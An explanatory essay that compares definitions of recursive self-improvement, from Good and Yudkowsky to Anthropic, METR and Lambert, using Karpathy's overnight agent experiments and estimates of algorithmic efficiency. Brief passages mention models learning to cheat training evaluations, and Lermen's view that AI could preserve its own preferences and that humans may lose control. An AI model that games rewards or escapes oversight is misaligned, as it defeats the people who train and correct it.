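# Recursive self-improvement in AI: competing definitions and the role of new ideas

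## How AI systems are improved, and what counts as a new idea

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help to make better AI systems, which then help to make even better ones. The mathematician I. J. Good described a version of it in the 1960s and called it an "intelligence explosion". For decades it remained a thought experiment, but AI companies now treat it as a practical prospect. *When AI builds itself*, an essay from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes how the company is handing a growing share of its development work to AI. The essay reserves the term for the endpoint of that trend, a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help. It says that nobody has reached that point and that it is not inevitable. Other writers use the term much more loosely.

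It is unclear whether AI must have new ideas to improve AI, or whether trying many things quickly is enough. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Axios in *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that the ideas behind the technology have always had to come from humans outside it, but he doubts this will slow progress for long. In his newsletter, *Import AI 455* (2026), he puts the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more, while conceding that AI cannot yet invent radical new ideas. He thinks it may not need to, because the field mostly advances when people enlarge part of a working system, see what breaks, fix that and enlarge it again. On this view, even an uncreative AI could improve itself, though more slowly than an inventive one.

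Clark works for a company with a stake in the answer, but he also reports evidence against his own side. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made a move (the 37th of one game) that experts found startlingly original. Clark thinks no AI insight in the ten years since has been more impressive, and he counts that as a weak sign against AI creativity.

### What goes into a better model

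A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer adjusts until the model handles text well. Developers can improve a system by changing the training compute, the data, the algorithms or the scaffold.

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to adjust a model's weights. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight for each token of training text. A token is a word or a piece of one. Training a model with one billion weights on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰, or 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. A developer who keeps the same methods but pays for ten times as much compute, spread over a bigger model and more text, will usually get a better model without any new ideas, though engineers may have to work hard to keep the larger run from failing.

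The kind of training data matters as well as the amount. In *autoresearch*, a small public project for training language models, Karpathy (2026) advises people with weak computers to switch to a dataset of simple short stories written by GPT-4. Because the stories are narrow in scope, a much smaller model can learn to produce reasonable ones.

Algorithms are the methods used to build and train a model, including the layout of the network, the rule for adjusting its weights, and the order in which training presents the data. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, each token passes through only a few parts of a large network, so the model can hold many more weights than it uses for any one token. Researchers measure improvements in algorithms as gains in algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. A method that reaches the same score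 with half the compute doubles algorithmic efficiency.

A scaffold is the code around a trained model that gives it tools, memory and a procedure. It can improve the model's results without changing its weights. For example, a model may fail to write a working program in one attempt but succeed on its third try if a scaffold runs each attempt and returns the error messages.

In practice these inputs change together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Clark cites MLE-Bench, an OpenAI test built on 75 machine-learning competitions. When it launched in October 2024, the best entry, OpenAI's o1 model inside an agent scaffold, scored 16.9%. By February 2026 the best score was 64.4%, from Google's Gemini 3 inside a scaffold that also searched. Both the model and the scaffold had changed, so we can't tell from the two scores alone how much each contributed.

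Training usually comes in stages, and the two that matter most here differ in what the model learns from. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text that people have already written. It assigns a probability to each token that might come next, and the computer then adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. The penalty for each token is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token, so a probability of one half gives a penalty of one bit and a quarter gives two bits.

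In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, an evaluator (a test, a proof checker, another model or a person) scores the attempt, and training makes the behaviour behind high scores more likely. Nobody has to write the solution beforehand, so the method can reward solutions that no human has thought of. But Clark points out that even in carefully built training tasks, cheating is sometimes the best way to get a high score, and the model then learns to cheat.

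### One project in four steps

Work on any of these inputs involves proposing ideas, choosing which to try, carrying them out and evaluating the results. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, released a project small enough to show all four steps. It was designed to let an AI agent run training experiments overnight on a single graphics processor. The agent may edit one file, which holds the model and its training method. A person writes a second file of plain-language instructions. A third file, which stays fixed, prepares the data and computes the score.

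The website Garry's List reproduces the log of a session in which the agent ran 83 experiments and kept 15 changes. One of these changes halved the batch, the amount of text the model processes before each adjustment of its weights, from about 524,000 tokens to about 262,000. The rationale for the proposal is that every experiment lasts exactly five minutes, and smaller batches allow more adjustments in that time, although each is based on less text. The agent chose to try this change before some other one, and executed it by altering the code and training the model for five minutes.

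The evaluation used text that the model had not trained on. The fixed code adds up the penalties and divides by the length of the text in bytes:

bits per byte = −(1/*B*) Σ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *B* is the number of bytes and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model assigned to the *i*-th token. A lower score is better. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens makes the score independent of vocabulary size, the number of different tokens the model uses. If the score improves, the agent keeps the change; otherwise it restores the earlier code and tries something else. Karpathy expects about twelve experiments an hour, or a hundred in a night.

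A five-minute test could easily favour changes that help only in the first five minutes of training. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026), in the magazine *Fortune*, describes how Karpathy checked for this after a longer run, in which the agent did 700 experiments over two days and found 20 improvements. When he applied all 20 to a larger but still fairly small model, it trained 11% faster. At least some of the gains therefore carried over, but the result doesn't show whether they would also carry over to a commercial model, which is much larger.

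Fewer than 3% of those 700 experiments led to an improvement, but the low success rate hardly mattered because each failure used few resources. A system can make progress this way even if it is poor at predicting which ideas will work. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a system based on the same principle, which implements hundreds of model-generated ideas in parallel and returns the results for the model to learn from. A company that can afford only a few very large training runs has to choose much more carefully which ideas to test.

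AI researchers tend to treat having ideas and carrying them out as different skills. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Fifteen drew that distinction, and they often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two said that models can already produce many ideas, and that the difficulty is telling the good ones from the bad. The ability to do this before seeing the results is called research taste, and whether it limits AI progress is disputed. The interviews predate the systems of 2026, so they are better evidence of how researchers divide up their work than of what AI can do now.

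Evaluation is the easiest step to overlook, because in Karpathy's project a person had decided how to judge results before the agent started. He claims that agents can work this way on any measure that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate", which is an important condition. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a study of how AI might pass from human-level to far greater ability, names evaluation as one of the most plausible practical barriers. According to the study, self-improvement might stall or go wrong quickly if the means of judging results cannot keep up with the number of results.

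### What "new" means

In *Computer Models of Creativity*, the philosopher Margaret Boden (2009) defines creativity as the ability to generate ideas that are both novel and valuable. She distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them, even if others had them first, from ideas that are new in history.

Boden's example of the difference between the two is BACON, a family of programs that researchers began building in the 1970s. From experimental data, BACON rediscovered Boyle's law on the pressure of gases and Kepler's third law on the orbits of planets. The laws were new to the program, but scientists had known them for centuries. The programmers had also told it to look for mathematical relationships, starting with the simplest. Boden suggests that the original scientists' real breakthrough was to ask whether nature follows mathematical patterns at all.

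In AI research, the practical version of her historical test is whether an idea is new to the field, meaning no researcher has already proposed it. Even the weaker test, whether the idea is new to the system, is awkward to apply to a language model. The model was trained on an enormous amount of published work, so an idea that looks like its own may come from a paper that neither it nor its users can identify.

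Whether an idea is useful is a separate question from whether it is new. Halving a batch is useful but not new to anybody, while a random rearrangement of a network may be new to the whole field and worthless. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025), a survey of methods for getting ideas from models, likewise requires both novelty and value, since ideas are arbitrary if they lack value and redundant if they lack novelty. An idea's value can also take a long time to show. One doctoral student told Field and colleagues that nobody can identify a paradigm-shifting idea in advance. A five-minute test would reject any idea that helps only in a large model.

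Boden also sorts creativity by how the new idea comes about. One kind, combinational creativity, joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. For example, engineers at Google built mixture-of-experts networks, which date from the early 1990s, into the transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all current language models.

Exploratory creativity means searching within an accepted way of thinking to find out what it contains. Neural architecture search automates this kind of search. Researchers specify a set of network parts and the permitted ways of connecting them, and a program tries out arrangements. Clark cites it as an early example of machines taking over the job of deciding what to vary.

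Transformational creativity changes the rules of the space, making previously impossible ideas possible. Boden's example is the chemist August Kekulé, who proposed that benzene is a ring when chemists assumed organic molecules were strings. The transformer is a fair candidate in AI. The leading language systems before it mostly read text one word at a time, carrying forward a running summary. The transformer dropped that requirement and connected the words directly, so a computer could train on all the positions in a passage at once. But attention, the connecting mechanism, had already been added to older systems, so a sceptic could call the transformer bold exploration rather than transformation.

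Boden finds no clear line between exploring and transforming, because any change of rule, however trivial, allows something that the old rules did not. She prefers to count superficial tweaks as exploration. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025), which turns her three kinds of creativity into procedures for language models, offers a workable test. Exploration changes the candidate solution within the existing rules, while transformation changes the rules that decide which solutions are admissible. By this test, Karpathy's agent was exploring, because it could redesign the network freely but could not change the scoring method or the five-minute limit.

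Blind trial and error can produce results its designers never imagined. Boden recounts an experiment at the University of Sussex in which a program evolved electronic circuits by random variation and selection, with the aim of making an oscillator. Although nobody had the idea of a radio, the program produced a primitive radio receiver that picked up the signal from a nearby computer monitor. Boden doubts that anyone could deliberately repeat such an accident, since it depended on incidental details such as a soldering iron left plugged in.

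She also holds that even the most original scientists spend nearly all their time exploring, which fits Clark's view of AI research as mostly unglamorous engineering. But exploration may not produce most of the progress, because a rare change of rules may contribute more than years of work within them.

### Two questions for any case

Any claim that AI has improved AI raises the question of who or what supplied the ideas. Karpathy gave an unusually clear answer about a later round of his project, which cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 (a 2019 OpenAI model) from 1.8 hours to 1.65. In a discussion on the forum Hacker News about whether the agent had done more than adjust settings, he replied that it had added new components to the network, some of which helped (achierius and Karpathy, 2026). He had also told it to look for inspiration in another public project with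 a similar aim. The components were new to his program, but people elsewhere had worked on the ideas first. Karpathy chose where to look, and the agent picked what to try, wrote the code and tested it.

Whether Karpathy's project counts as recursive self-improvement depends on the definition. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, finds that researchers use "self-improvement" for models that revise their own answers, models that train on their own output, agents that rewrite their own code, and systems that carry out AI research. Karpathy's project belongs in the last group. Kahn judges that it was not quite recursive self-improvement, because the agent was improving a different and much smaller model. The smaller model did no research itself.

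## What "recursive self-improvement" has been taken to mean

Kahn didn't call Karpathy's project recursive self-improvement because the agent was improving a model other than itself. A model that helps build its successor is also improving a different model, so his standard would rule out most of what AI companies now call by that name. The companies don't agree on when to use the term either. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that recursive self-improvement had not happened yet. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes OpenAI as seeing "early signs" of it in existing systems. Both companies reported that AI was writing around 80% of their code, so they seem to disagree more about the meaning of the term than about the facts.

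### From Good to Bostrom

Good made his argument in 1965, in two sentences that Salvaggio (2026) quotes in full in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He did not need to ask whether the machine could have new ideas, because he had assumed it was better than people at everything intellectual.

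Good's conclusion is less certain than he made it sound. If his premises hold, the machine can design one better machine, but an explosion needs a long series of them, each arriving quickly and improving enough on the last to keep the series going. Good also treated design as purely intellectual work. *From AGI to ASI* objects that AI is not an "armchair science", because even fully automated researchers would need time, computers, energy and money to run experiments and train models.

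Nobody is sure who coined the phrase "recursive self-improvement", but Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, think it may have been Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. He popularised it in work from 2001 and 2008 that extended Good's argument. In 2007 Yudkowsky described a "seed AI", an AI designed to understand, modify and recursively improve itself. He thought the design would bring benefits only once the AI had some intelligence to apply, and that true recursive self-improvement would come later still, after the AI had gained general intelligence and a good understanding of itself. He rejected the idea, suggested by the name, that a seed AI is a tiny program that grows into an intelligent one.

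Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quotes that passage and another from 2008. In the later one, Yudkowsky described recursion as giving an AI the task of redesigning its own cognitive algorithms, the procedures by which it thinks. A chess program that learns from its games gets better at chess but doesn't change how it learns. Yudkowsky's AI would improve how it learns and reasons, then use the improved methods to look for further improvements.

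In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers tried to supply the step that Good had skipped. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), a survey of writers from Good onwards, reproduces his terms. AI+ is AI of greater than human level, and AI++ is AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers argued that there will be AI+, and that if there is AI+, there will be AI++. He based the second claim on a "proportionality thesis", which says that whenever intelligence rises, or at least rises in a certain way, the ability to design intelligent systems rises in proportion.

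A hypothetical example shows how much the argument depends on the thesis. If each machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the machine after ten generations is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times as intelligent as the first, and intelligence keeps growing without limit. But self-improvement could also go on forever without an explosion. If the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, every machine improves on the one before, yet none is ever more than about 21% more intelligent than the first.

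Yudkowsky returned to the problem in 2013, calling it "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI might put extra computing power or better algorithms into cognitive work, and that work might produce larger brains, faster brains or better designs for minds. How much each unit of investment returns is then an open question. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), also distinguished the process from its outcome. He wrote that an early AI could design an improved version of itself, and that this recursive self-improvement *might* continue long enough to result in an intelligence explosion. Some later writers have again included the outcome in the definition.

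### One laboratory, several verdicts

A hypothetical example makes current definitions easier to compare. Suppose a laboratory used to take twelve months to make each new model, with no help from AI. It then makes Model A, which can write most of the code and run the experiments, while people still choose the projects. With A's help, the laboratory finishes Model B in six months. B takes over A's work but doesn't speed up development any further, so Model C also takes six months. Staff and computing power stay the same throughout, and each model is better than the last by the same proportion.

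According to a note from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, everyone uses "recursive self-improvement" for some feedback from the capabilities of models to the improvement of models. METR counts Karpathy and Elon Musk among the people for whom any such feedback is enough. The glossary of *From AGI to ASI* defines the term about as broadly, covering various ways in which AI systems contribute to improving AI, including automating research and producing better training data. Axios also used the term broadly in May 2026, for AI that helps speed up AI research. By this definition, the laboratory has achieved recursive self-improvement, because Model A helped to make Model B.

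A broad definition helps people notice the process early, but Cunningham and colleagues remark that it could apply to almost any technology since the dawn of humanity. People have long used hammers to make better hammers, and engineers use computers to design faster computers. We also can't tell how strong a feedback loop is just from knowing that it exists.

The laboratory does not qualify as recursive self-improvement if the term requires a system to rewrite itself. Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, objects that people now apply it whenever AI automates AI research. He argues that Yudkowsky used it in 2008 to mean one particular AI improving itself by rewriting the algorithm it runs on. Lermen's example is a model that detects that its working memory is too small for research and edits that memory directly. A current model might detect the same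 problem, but it has no special insight into its own workings that would show it what to change. It would have to do what human researchers do, such as prepare data, tune settings and build training tasks, and see whether the scores rise. Model A did this kind of work on a different model.

Lermen thinks the difference matters for speed and for safety. An AI that understood its own design could improve itself in quick steps, and he considers it highly likely that its capability would then rise very rapidly. It would probably also understand how its preferences were encoded, which might help it keep them intact. An AI that builds successors it doesn't understand goes through slower cycles, and each generation may drift further from the original goals. Despite his complaint about the word, Lermen expects automated research to speed up AI development substantially, and he thinks that people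 will by default lose control in either case.

It is not always clear whether a system is rewriting itself or building a successor. *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, an online forum discussion, opens by distinguishing "easy" and "hard" forms. In the easy form, AI researchers replace human ones and develop better AI. In the hard form, a system changes its own architecture but keeps exactly the same memories and goals. One reply is that this is more of a continuum, and another is a question about how a new version of a system differs from a successor. The answer given is that a successor starts training from scratch, whereas a system that rewrites itself loses nothing stored in its old weights. This criterion is usable, but a model that starts with copied weights and then trains further would fall somewhere in between.

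Other definitions require each version to be better at *making improvements*, as well as better in general. Lermen quotes one from the wiki of the forum LessWrong: "making improvements on one's own ability of making self-improvements". METR classifies LessWrong differently, among those who accept any feedback, though it may have had another page in mind.

Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, gives this idea a formal version. He counts the work, for example in hours or computer operations, that a system needs in order to produce a better system. A round of development shows "positive recursive gain" if it meets two conditions. The existing system must help to produce its successor, so that changing some part of the system would change how the successor came about. The successor must then be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a greater one with the same resources.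 For the case of less work, the condition is

*w*(successor, *q*) < *w*(producer, *q*)

where *w* is the least work needed for an improvement of size *q*, given the same information about the task. Recursive self-improvement, for Sunehag, requires such gains over successive generations.

He measures each improvement against the system that produced it, because a fixed target can become easier to reach even if improving on the latest model does not. The inequality also can't hold forever at the same *q*. If work is counted in whole steps and the first system needs 100, the number can fall at most 99 times before it reaches one. A longer run of gains requires bigger improvements or a change in the information allowed.

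Whether the invented laboratory shows any recursive gain depends on what counts as the system. If the system is the model alone, neither round shows a gain, because the old model did nothing to produce A, and although A helped produce B, B is no better than A at producing the next model. When Sunehag discusses AI development, however, he includes the human researchers in the system along with the AI agents. The laboratory as a whole did produce A, and with A it could make the next improvement with less human work. Under this definition, the laboratory shows one round of positive recursive gain, but not a second.

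Even the single gain depends on which work we count. People may have done less while machines did more, and Sunehag recommends counting the two separately. If a project needs six months of human work and six months of computation, and both can run at the same time, halving the human work saves no time. He also notes that progress can accelerate even when each comparable improvement takes more total work, if enough extra people and machines contribute. Since an acceleration may only reflect a larger effort, his definition is good for testing whether the process is really recursive.

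Anthropic's definition concerns who does the work, and requires AI to build its successor with no human help. Marina Favaro and Clark, who wrote Anthropic's essay, separately describe a future in which AI development is largely automated and efficiency gains compound, while people still set research directions and judge the results. They think the evidence points towards that future, but they don't count it as full recursive self-improvement. The invented laboratory doesn't qualify either, because people choose its projects.

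Full autonomy is a sensible threshold for questions about control, since beyond it nobody has to take part in deciding what the next system will be like, but it is a poor guide to speed. Cunningham's survey includes three milestones from the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra. A field reaches "adequacy" when AIs can just barely keep producing without people. At "parity", removing the AIs would slow progress more than removing all the people. At "supremacy", removing the people would make the field more productive. An AI company at adequacy could meet Anthropic's definition and still work more slowly than one that kept its staff.

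Clark has also used the term less strictly, in *Import AI 460* (Clark, 2026), which distinguishes a "maximalist" version, in which an AI system is smart enough to design its own successor autonomously, from a "prosaic" one, in which the AI companies begin to see a compounding speed-up in their own productivity. The invented laboratory does not meet the maximalist version. It would have seemed to meet the prosaic one when Model B arrived in half the usual time, and it became clear only with Model C that the speed-up had happened once and had not compounded. Real companies are hard to judge for the same reason, because a single jump in productivity doesn't show whether another will follow.

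Lambert's definition requires a closed loop that speeds up. Models must be able to keep improving themselves and producing more models, each new model must yield bigger improvements than the last, and the process must not lose efficiency as it continues. METR reads this as requiring growth faster than exponential. Lambert doubts that AI development will meet these conditions. He calls the likely outcome "lossy self-improvement", in which models become central to building models, but friction, such as the limited number of tasks one person can direct, keeps progress closer to linear. The invented laboratory is a simple case of this, since AI gives it a real gain but the next model adds nothing further.

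### Which definitions require ideas

In the interview *What happens when AI starts building itself?* (2026), the startup founder Richard Socher says that recursive self-improvement requires the "entire process of ideation, implementation and validation" to be automatic, beginning with ideas for AI research. He considers asking an AI to improve something else, whether a machine-learning system or a letter, just improvement. He complains that many people think "auto-research" is already enough, so his definition would seem to exclude projects like Karpathy's.

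AI Engineer (2026), a conference website, summarises the research loop that Socher described in his July talk there. In that loop, the AI proposes and implements ideas, runs experiments, checks the results for cheating and chance variation, and uses what it learns to choose the next experiment. The AI therefore does all four steps of research, including the choice that people kept in the invented laboratory. Socher has a commercial interest in a demanding definition. He says that nobody has achieved recursive self-improvement yet, and NDTV reports that his company, Recursive Superintelligence, launched with $650 million in funding to pursue it.

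The other definitions differ in how much they leave to people:

| Definition | What it requires | Must AI supply the ideas? | Does the invented laboratory qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any feedback | AI contributes to making better AI | No | Yes |
| Self-rewriting | A system redesigns its own workings | Yes, for the redesign | No |
| Recursive gain | Each version helps to make a successor that is better at making improvements | No | No, at most one round |
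| Full autonomy | AI can build its successor without people | Yes, whatever ideas the successor needs | No |
| Full research cycle | AI proposes, implements and validates research ideas | Yes, explicitly | No |
| Compounding speed-up | AI companies become faster and the gains build on each other | No | No, the speed-up happens once |
| Lambert's closed loop | Models keep producing better models, with growing gains and no loss of efficiency | Yes, if the loop is fully closed | No |

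Good's machine could do everything, including having ideas. Recent writers have had to separate these abilities because current systems are much better at some than at others. Cunningham's survey gives an example from the forecasting project *AI 2027*. A "superhuman coder" can do any coding task that the best engineer at an AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. A "superhuman AI researcher" can do the whole job of the best human researcher. Model A could be a superhuman coder even if people still chose the projects.

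But none of these definitions requires ideas to pass Boden's test of being new in history. A system that built its successor alone by applying published methods with more compute and data would satisfy Anthropic's definition, at least for that generation, without having thought of anything new to the field. Socher's wording also allows this, because an automatic process can produce an idea that a researcher has already published.

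### Why some economists avoid the term

Cunningham and eight other economists kept "recursive self-improvement" in the title of their paper but decided not to use it as a technical term. Two of them explained in a note for METR that the conflicting definitions had caused too much confusion. METR wants to forecast how capable AI will become, and for that purpose the strength of the feedback matters more than what it is called. The paper therefore distinguishes four things that people often conflate.

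A system has a *feedback loop* when its outputs later become its inputs. The hypothetical laboratory has one, and AI development has long had them.

*R&D automatability* means that AI can autonomously make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at equal cost. The laboratory's research is not automatable if staff choose the projects because Model A can't, but it might be if they do so because a law requires it.

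*Self-sustaining acceleration* means that AI systems alone can keep AI progress speeding up, without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. In the paper's simplest model, this happens when a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency raises the rate of further improvement by more than 1%. The laboratory speeds up between A and B, then continues at a steady pace. Cunningham and colleagues allow for such temporary spurts, since strong feedback may later weaken. If the laboratory had also doubled its computing power between A and B, the shorter development time would be much weaker evidence of feedback from AI.

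The paper keeps the term *intelligence explosion* for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Changing the laboratory's development times shows how this differs from acceleration. Suppose B takes six months and every later model takes half as long as the one before. The times, in months, add up to

6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12

so an unlimited number of models would arrive within a year. If each were better by the same proportion, capability would become infinite by the end of that year. Now suppose the times fall more slowly, to a half, a third and a quarter of the original six months:

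6 + 3 + 2 + 1.5 + …

This sum has no limit, so capability would be finite at every date, even though progress would keep getting faster. The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones, quoted in Cunningham's survey, call it a "Type I" growth explosion when growth rates rise without limit but stay finite at any moment, and a "Type II" explosion when output becomes infinite in finite time. Neither kind could continue indefinitely in a real laboratory. *From AGI to ASI* notes that friction in natural systems usually slows growth long before it reaches infinity, which produces an S-shaped curve.

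Other writers mean much less by an explosion. Ho and Whitfill, in a 2025 essay that the survey also quotes, describe a "software intelligence explosion" as multiple years of AI progress compressed into a single year through software advances alone. Read literally, that description covers the invented laboratory, which makes two years' progress at the old pace in each year. But Ho and Whitfill also have in mind AIs that make smarter AIs, which then make even smarter ones, so they don't mean the laboratory.

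Full autonomy and acceleration can each occur without the other. If the laboratory let AI choose the projects but models still arrived every six months, development would be fully autonomous without accelerating. Development would accelerate without being fully autonomous if people kept choosing the projects and each model halved the time needed to develop the next. Continued acceleration might eventually require full autonomy, because the time people take to choose projects could become the limit. If they needed a month to choose the projects for each model, no model could take less than a month.

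Good inferred an explosion from the existence of a machine that could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues argue that he missed that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if the feedback runs into a bottleneck.

Public arguments about AI companies often make a similar jump. Evidence that AI writes most of a company's code supports the claim that a feedback loop exists, but it doesn't show that AI could do the research alone or that each gain will lead to a larger one. A company may truthfully report early signs of recursive self-improvement in the broad sense, and a reader who knows the term from Good or Yudkowsky may conclude that an intelligence explosion is close.

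Critics can make the opposite mistake of treating evidence that people still supply the important ideas as a refutation of acceleration, when it refutes only full autonomy. Favaro and Clark argue that even if Claude never acquires good research taste, people could spend most of their time setting directions while it does the rest, and the gains could still compound. People who reject the term can also disagree about what will happen. Lambert and Lermen both deny that present AI research meets their definitions, but Lambert expects roughly linear progress, while Lermen expects rapid progress and an eventual loss of human control.

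## Where past gains in language models came from

People supplied nearly all the ideas behind today's language models, and AI did little of the research. The history of those models still bears on Clark's view that AI may not need radical new ideas to improve itself. His view is more plausible if most of the gains came from more computing power, better training text and small refinements than if they came from a few rare insights.

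### A few insights or many small ones

The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about this long before language models were any good. Their best-known exchange took place on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008, and they met for a second round on stage in June 2011, according to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a page on LessWrong. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden takeoff in AI capability.)

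By 1998, Hanson and Yudkowsky were already debating whether AI progress comes from a few big insights or many small ones. In a mailing list message that Yudkowsky (1998) answered, Hanson argued that if most progress came from "a half dozen big win insights", someone could write them all on one short page, and anyone who understood it would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. This was plainly not so, which Hanson took as a sign that progress depends on many little insights that take years of reading and experience to accumulate. Yudkowsky replied by citing a new biological finding that challenged the view of evolution as a series of many tiny mutations.

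*Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers* quotes Yudkowsky at the 2011 debate describing AI as a deeply confusing issue "whose answer is probably not very complicated". If he was right, a small team with the right insight might overtake a much larger organisation. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, a post written after the debate, Hanson credited AI's recent successes mostly to cheaper hardware, which let people apply old methods more vigorously, and to better ways of combining many small contributions. He gave little credit to new architectures. He argued that future superintelligences would owe their abilities mainly to vast mental content and computing resources.

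In a conversation with Hanson, staff of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2016) suggested how he and Yudkowsky could both be partly right. A few insights might let an AI quickly learn how to improve in many areas. The finished system might be very complicated, but a small set of learning algorithms would have produced it. Language models fit this description well. A transformer's design can be written down in a few pages, while its billions of weights hold what it learned from human writing. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later forum post, says Hanson was right about content because the most useful current systems rely so heavily on imitating people.

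In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says he would like to see, as evidence, examples of big, "lumpy" innovations that greatly improved performance. Finding them requires a way to measure how much each innovation contributed.

### How fast the required compute falls

Researchers usually measure an innovation by the training compute it saves. Suppose that reaching a certain score takes 8.1 × 10²³ operations today, and that the requirement falls threefold each year. It will be 2.7 × 10²³ next year, 9 × 10²² the year after, and 10²² after four years, which is 81 times less than at the start. In general, the compute needed after *t* years is

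*C*(*t*) = *C*(0) / 3ᵗ

A developer can use the saving to train the same model with less compute or a better model with the same compute. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year and training compute quadruples, their product, called "effective compute", grows twelvefold. Because the two factors multiply, researchers compare them by their logarithms. Algorithms contribute log 3 / log 12, or about 44% of the growth, and compute contributes the other 56%.

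"Algorithmic progress" is a poor name for the first factor, because it covers everything that compute does not explain, including better data. Beren Millidge (2025) makes the same objection in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) applied the method to image recognition, where the compute needed to match a well-known 2012 system fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. The paper also describes a 2013 review by Katja Grace of older fields such as chess and physics simulation. Grace found that algorithms had contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much to progress as hardware, mostly through small improvements that made progress fairly smooth. Her finding supports Hanson's view, although she warned that researchers tend to measure problems where progress is fast.

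The standard estimate for language models comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, who analysed hundreds of published models and found that the compute required in pretraining fell about threefold a year. Ho has since revised his view. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he collects newer estimates, including another from his own group, one by Scher, and one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, and adds a guess of his own:

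| Estimate | Part of training covered | Yearly fall in required compute | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Scher, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 20× | 2× to 200× |
| Ho's guess in the Epoch AI essay | All training | 10× | 2× to 50× |

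The ranges are so wide because developers rarely publish how much compute they used, and few tests stay useful for long enough to compare old models with new ones. Ho points out that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold monthly gain continued for a year, the total would be an absurd 5¹², or more than 200 million. Ho's 2024 paper also assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, which is false. Whitfill has argued that, because of this assumption, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than the estimate.

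Cunningham and colleagues found that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. GPT-2 is very small by current standards, so this is weak evidence about gains in the largest models.

Ho is also suspicious of the high estimates because GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 look broadly alike in design. The two models came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency had grown tenfold a year, the later model's methods should be about a million times as efficient. Some of the gain must have come from something other than a steady supply of new designs.

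### One design, growing budgets

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran experiments to find where the gains came from. They say the 2024 estimate implies a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They replaced the components of a small modern transformer with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much extra compute the model then needed to predict unseen text equally well.

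Most components gave less than a twofold improvement. Multiplying the individual gains, including the change from the older design to the transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold improvement, but the measured combined improvement was 7.9-fold. Even with generous allowances for untested innovations, such as mixture-of-experts networks and better data, the total stayed below 100-fold.

The missing gains appeared when Gundlach and colleagues varied the size of the models. They trained transformers and long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), an older word-by-word design, at sizes from about 1.6 million to 29 million weights. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy level of performance and 29 times less to reach a harder one.

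A scaling law, a formula relating a model's error to its training compute, explains how the lead can grow. Each design's error, above a floor that no model can get below, falls roughly as

error = *a* × *C*^(−α)

where *C* is the training compute and α sets how quickly extra compute helps. Let *f*(*C*) be the transformer's advantage, so that a transformer with compute *C*/*f*(*C*) matches an LSTM with compute *C*. Setting the two errors equal and solving gives

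*f*(*C*) = *k* × *C*^(1 − α_LSTM/α_transformer)

where *k* is a constant. If the two designs have the same α, the exponent is zero and the advantage is the same at every budget. If the transformer's α is larger, its advantage keeps growing as budgets grow.

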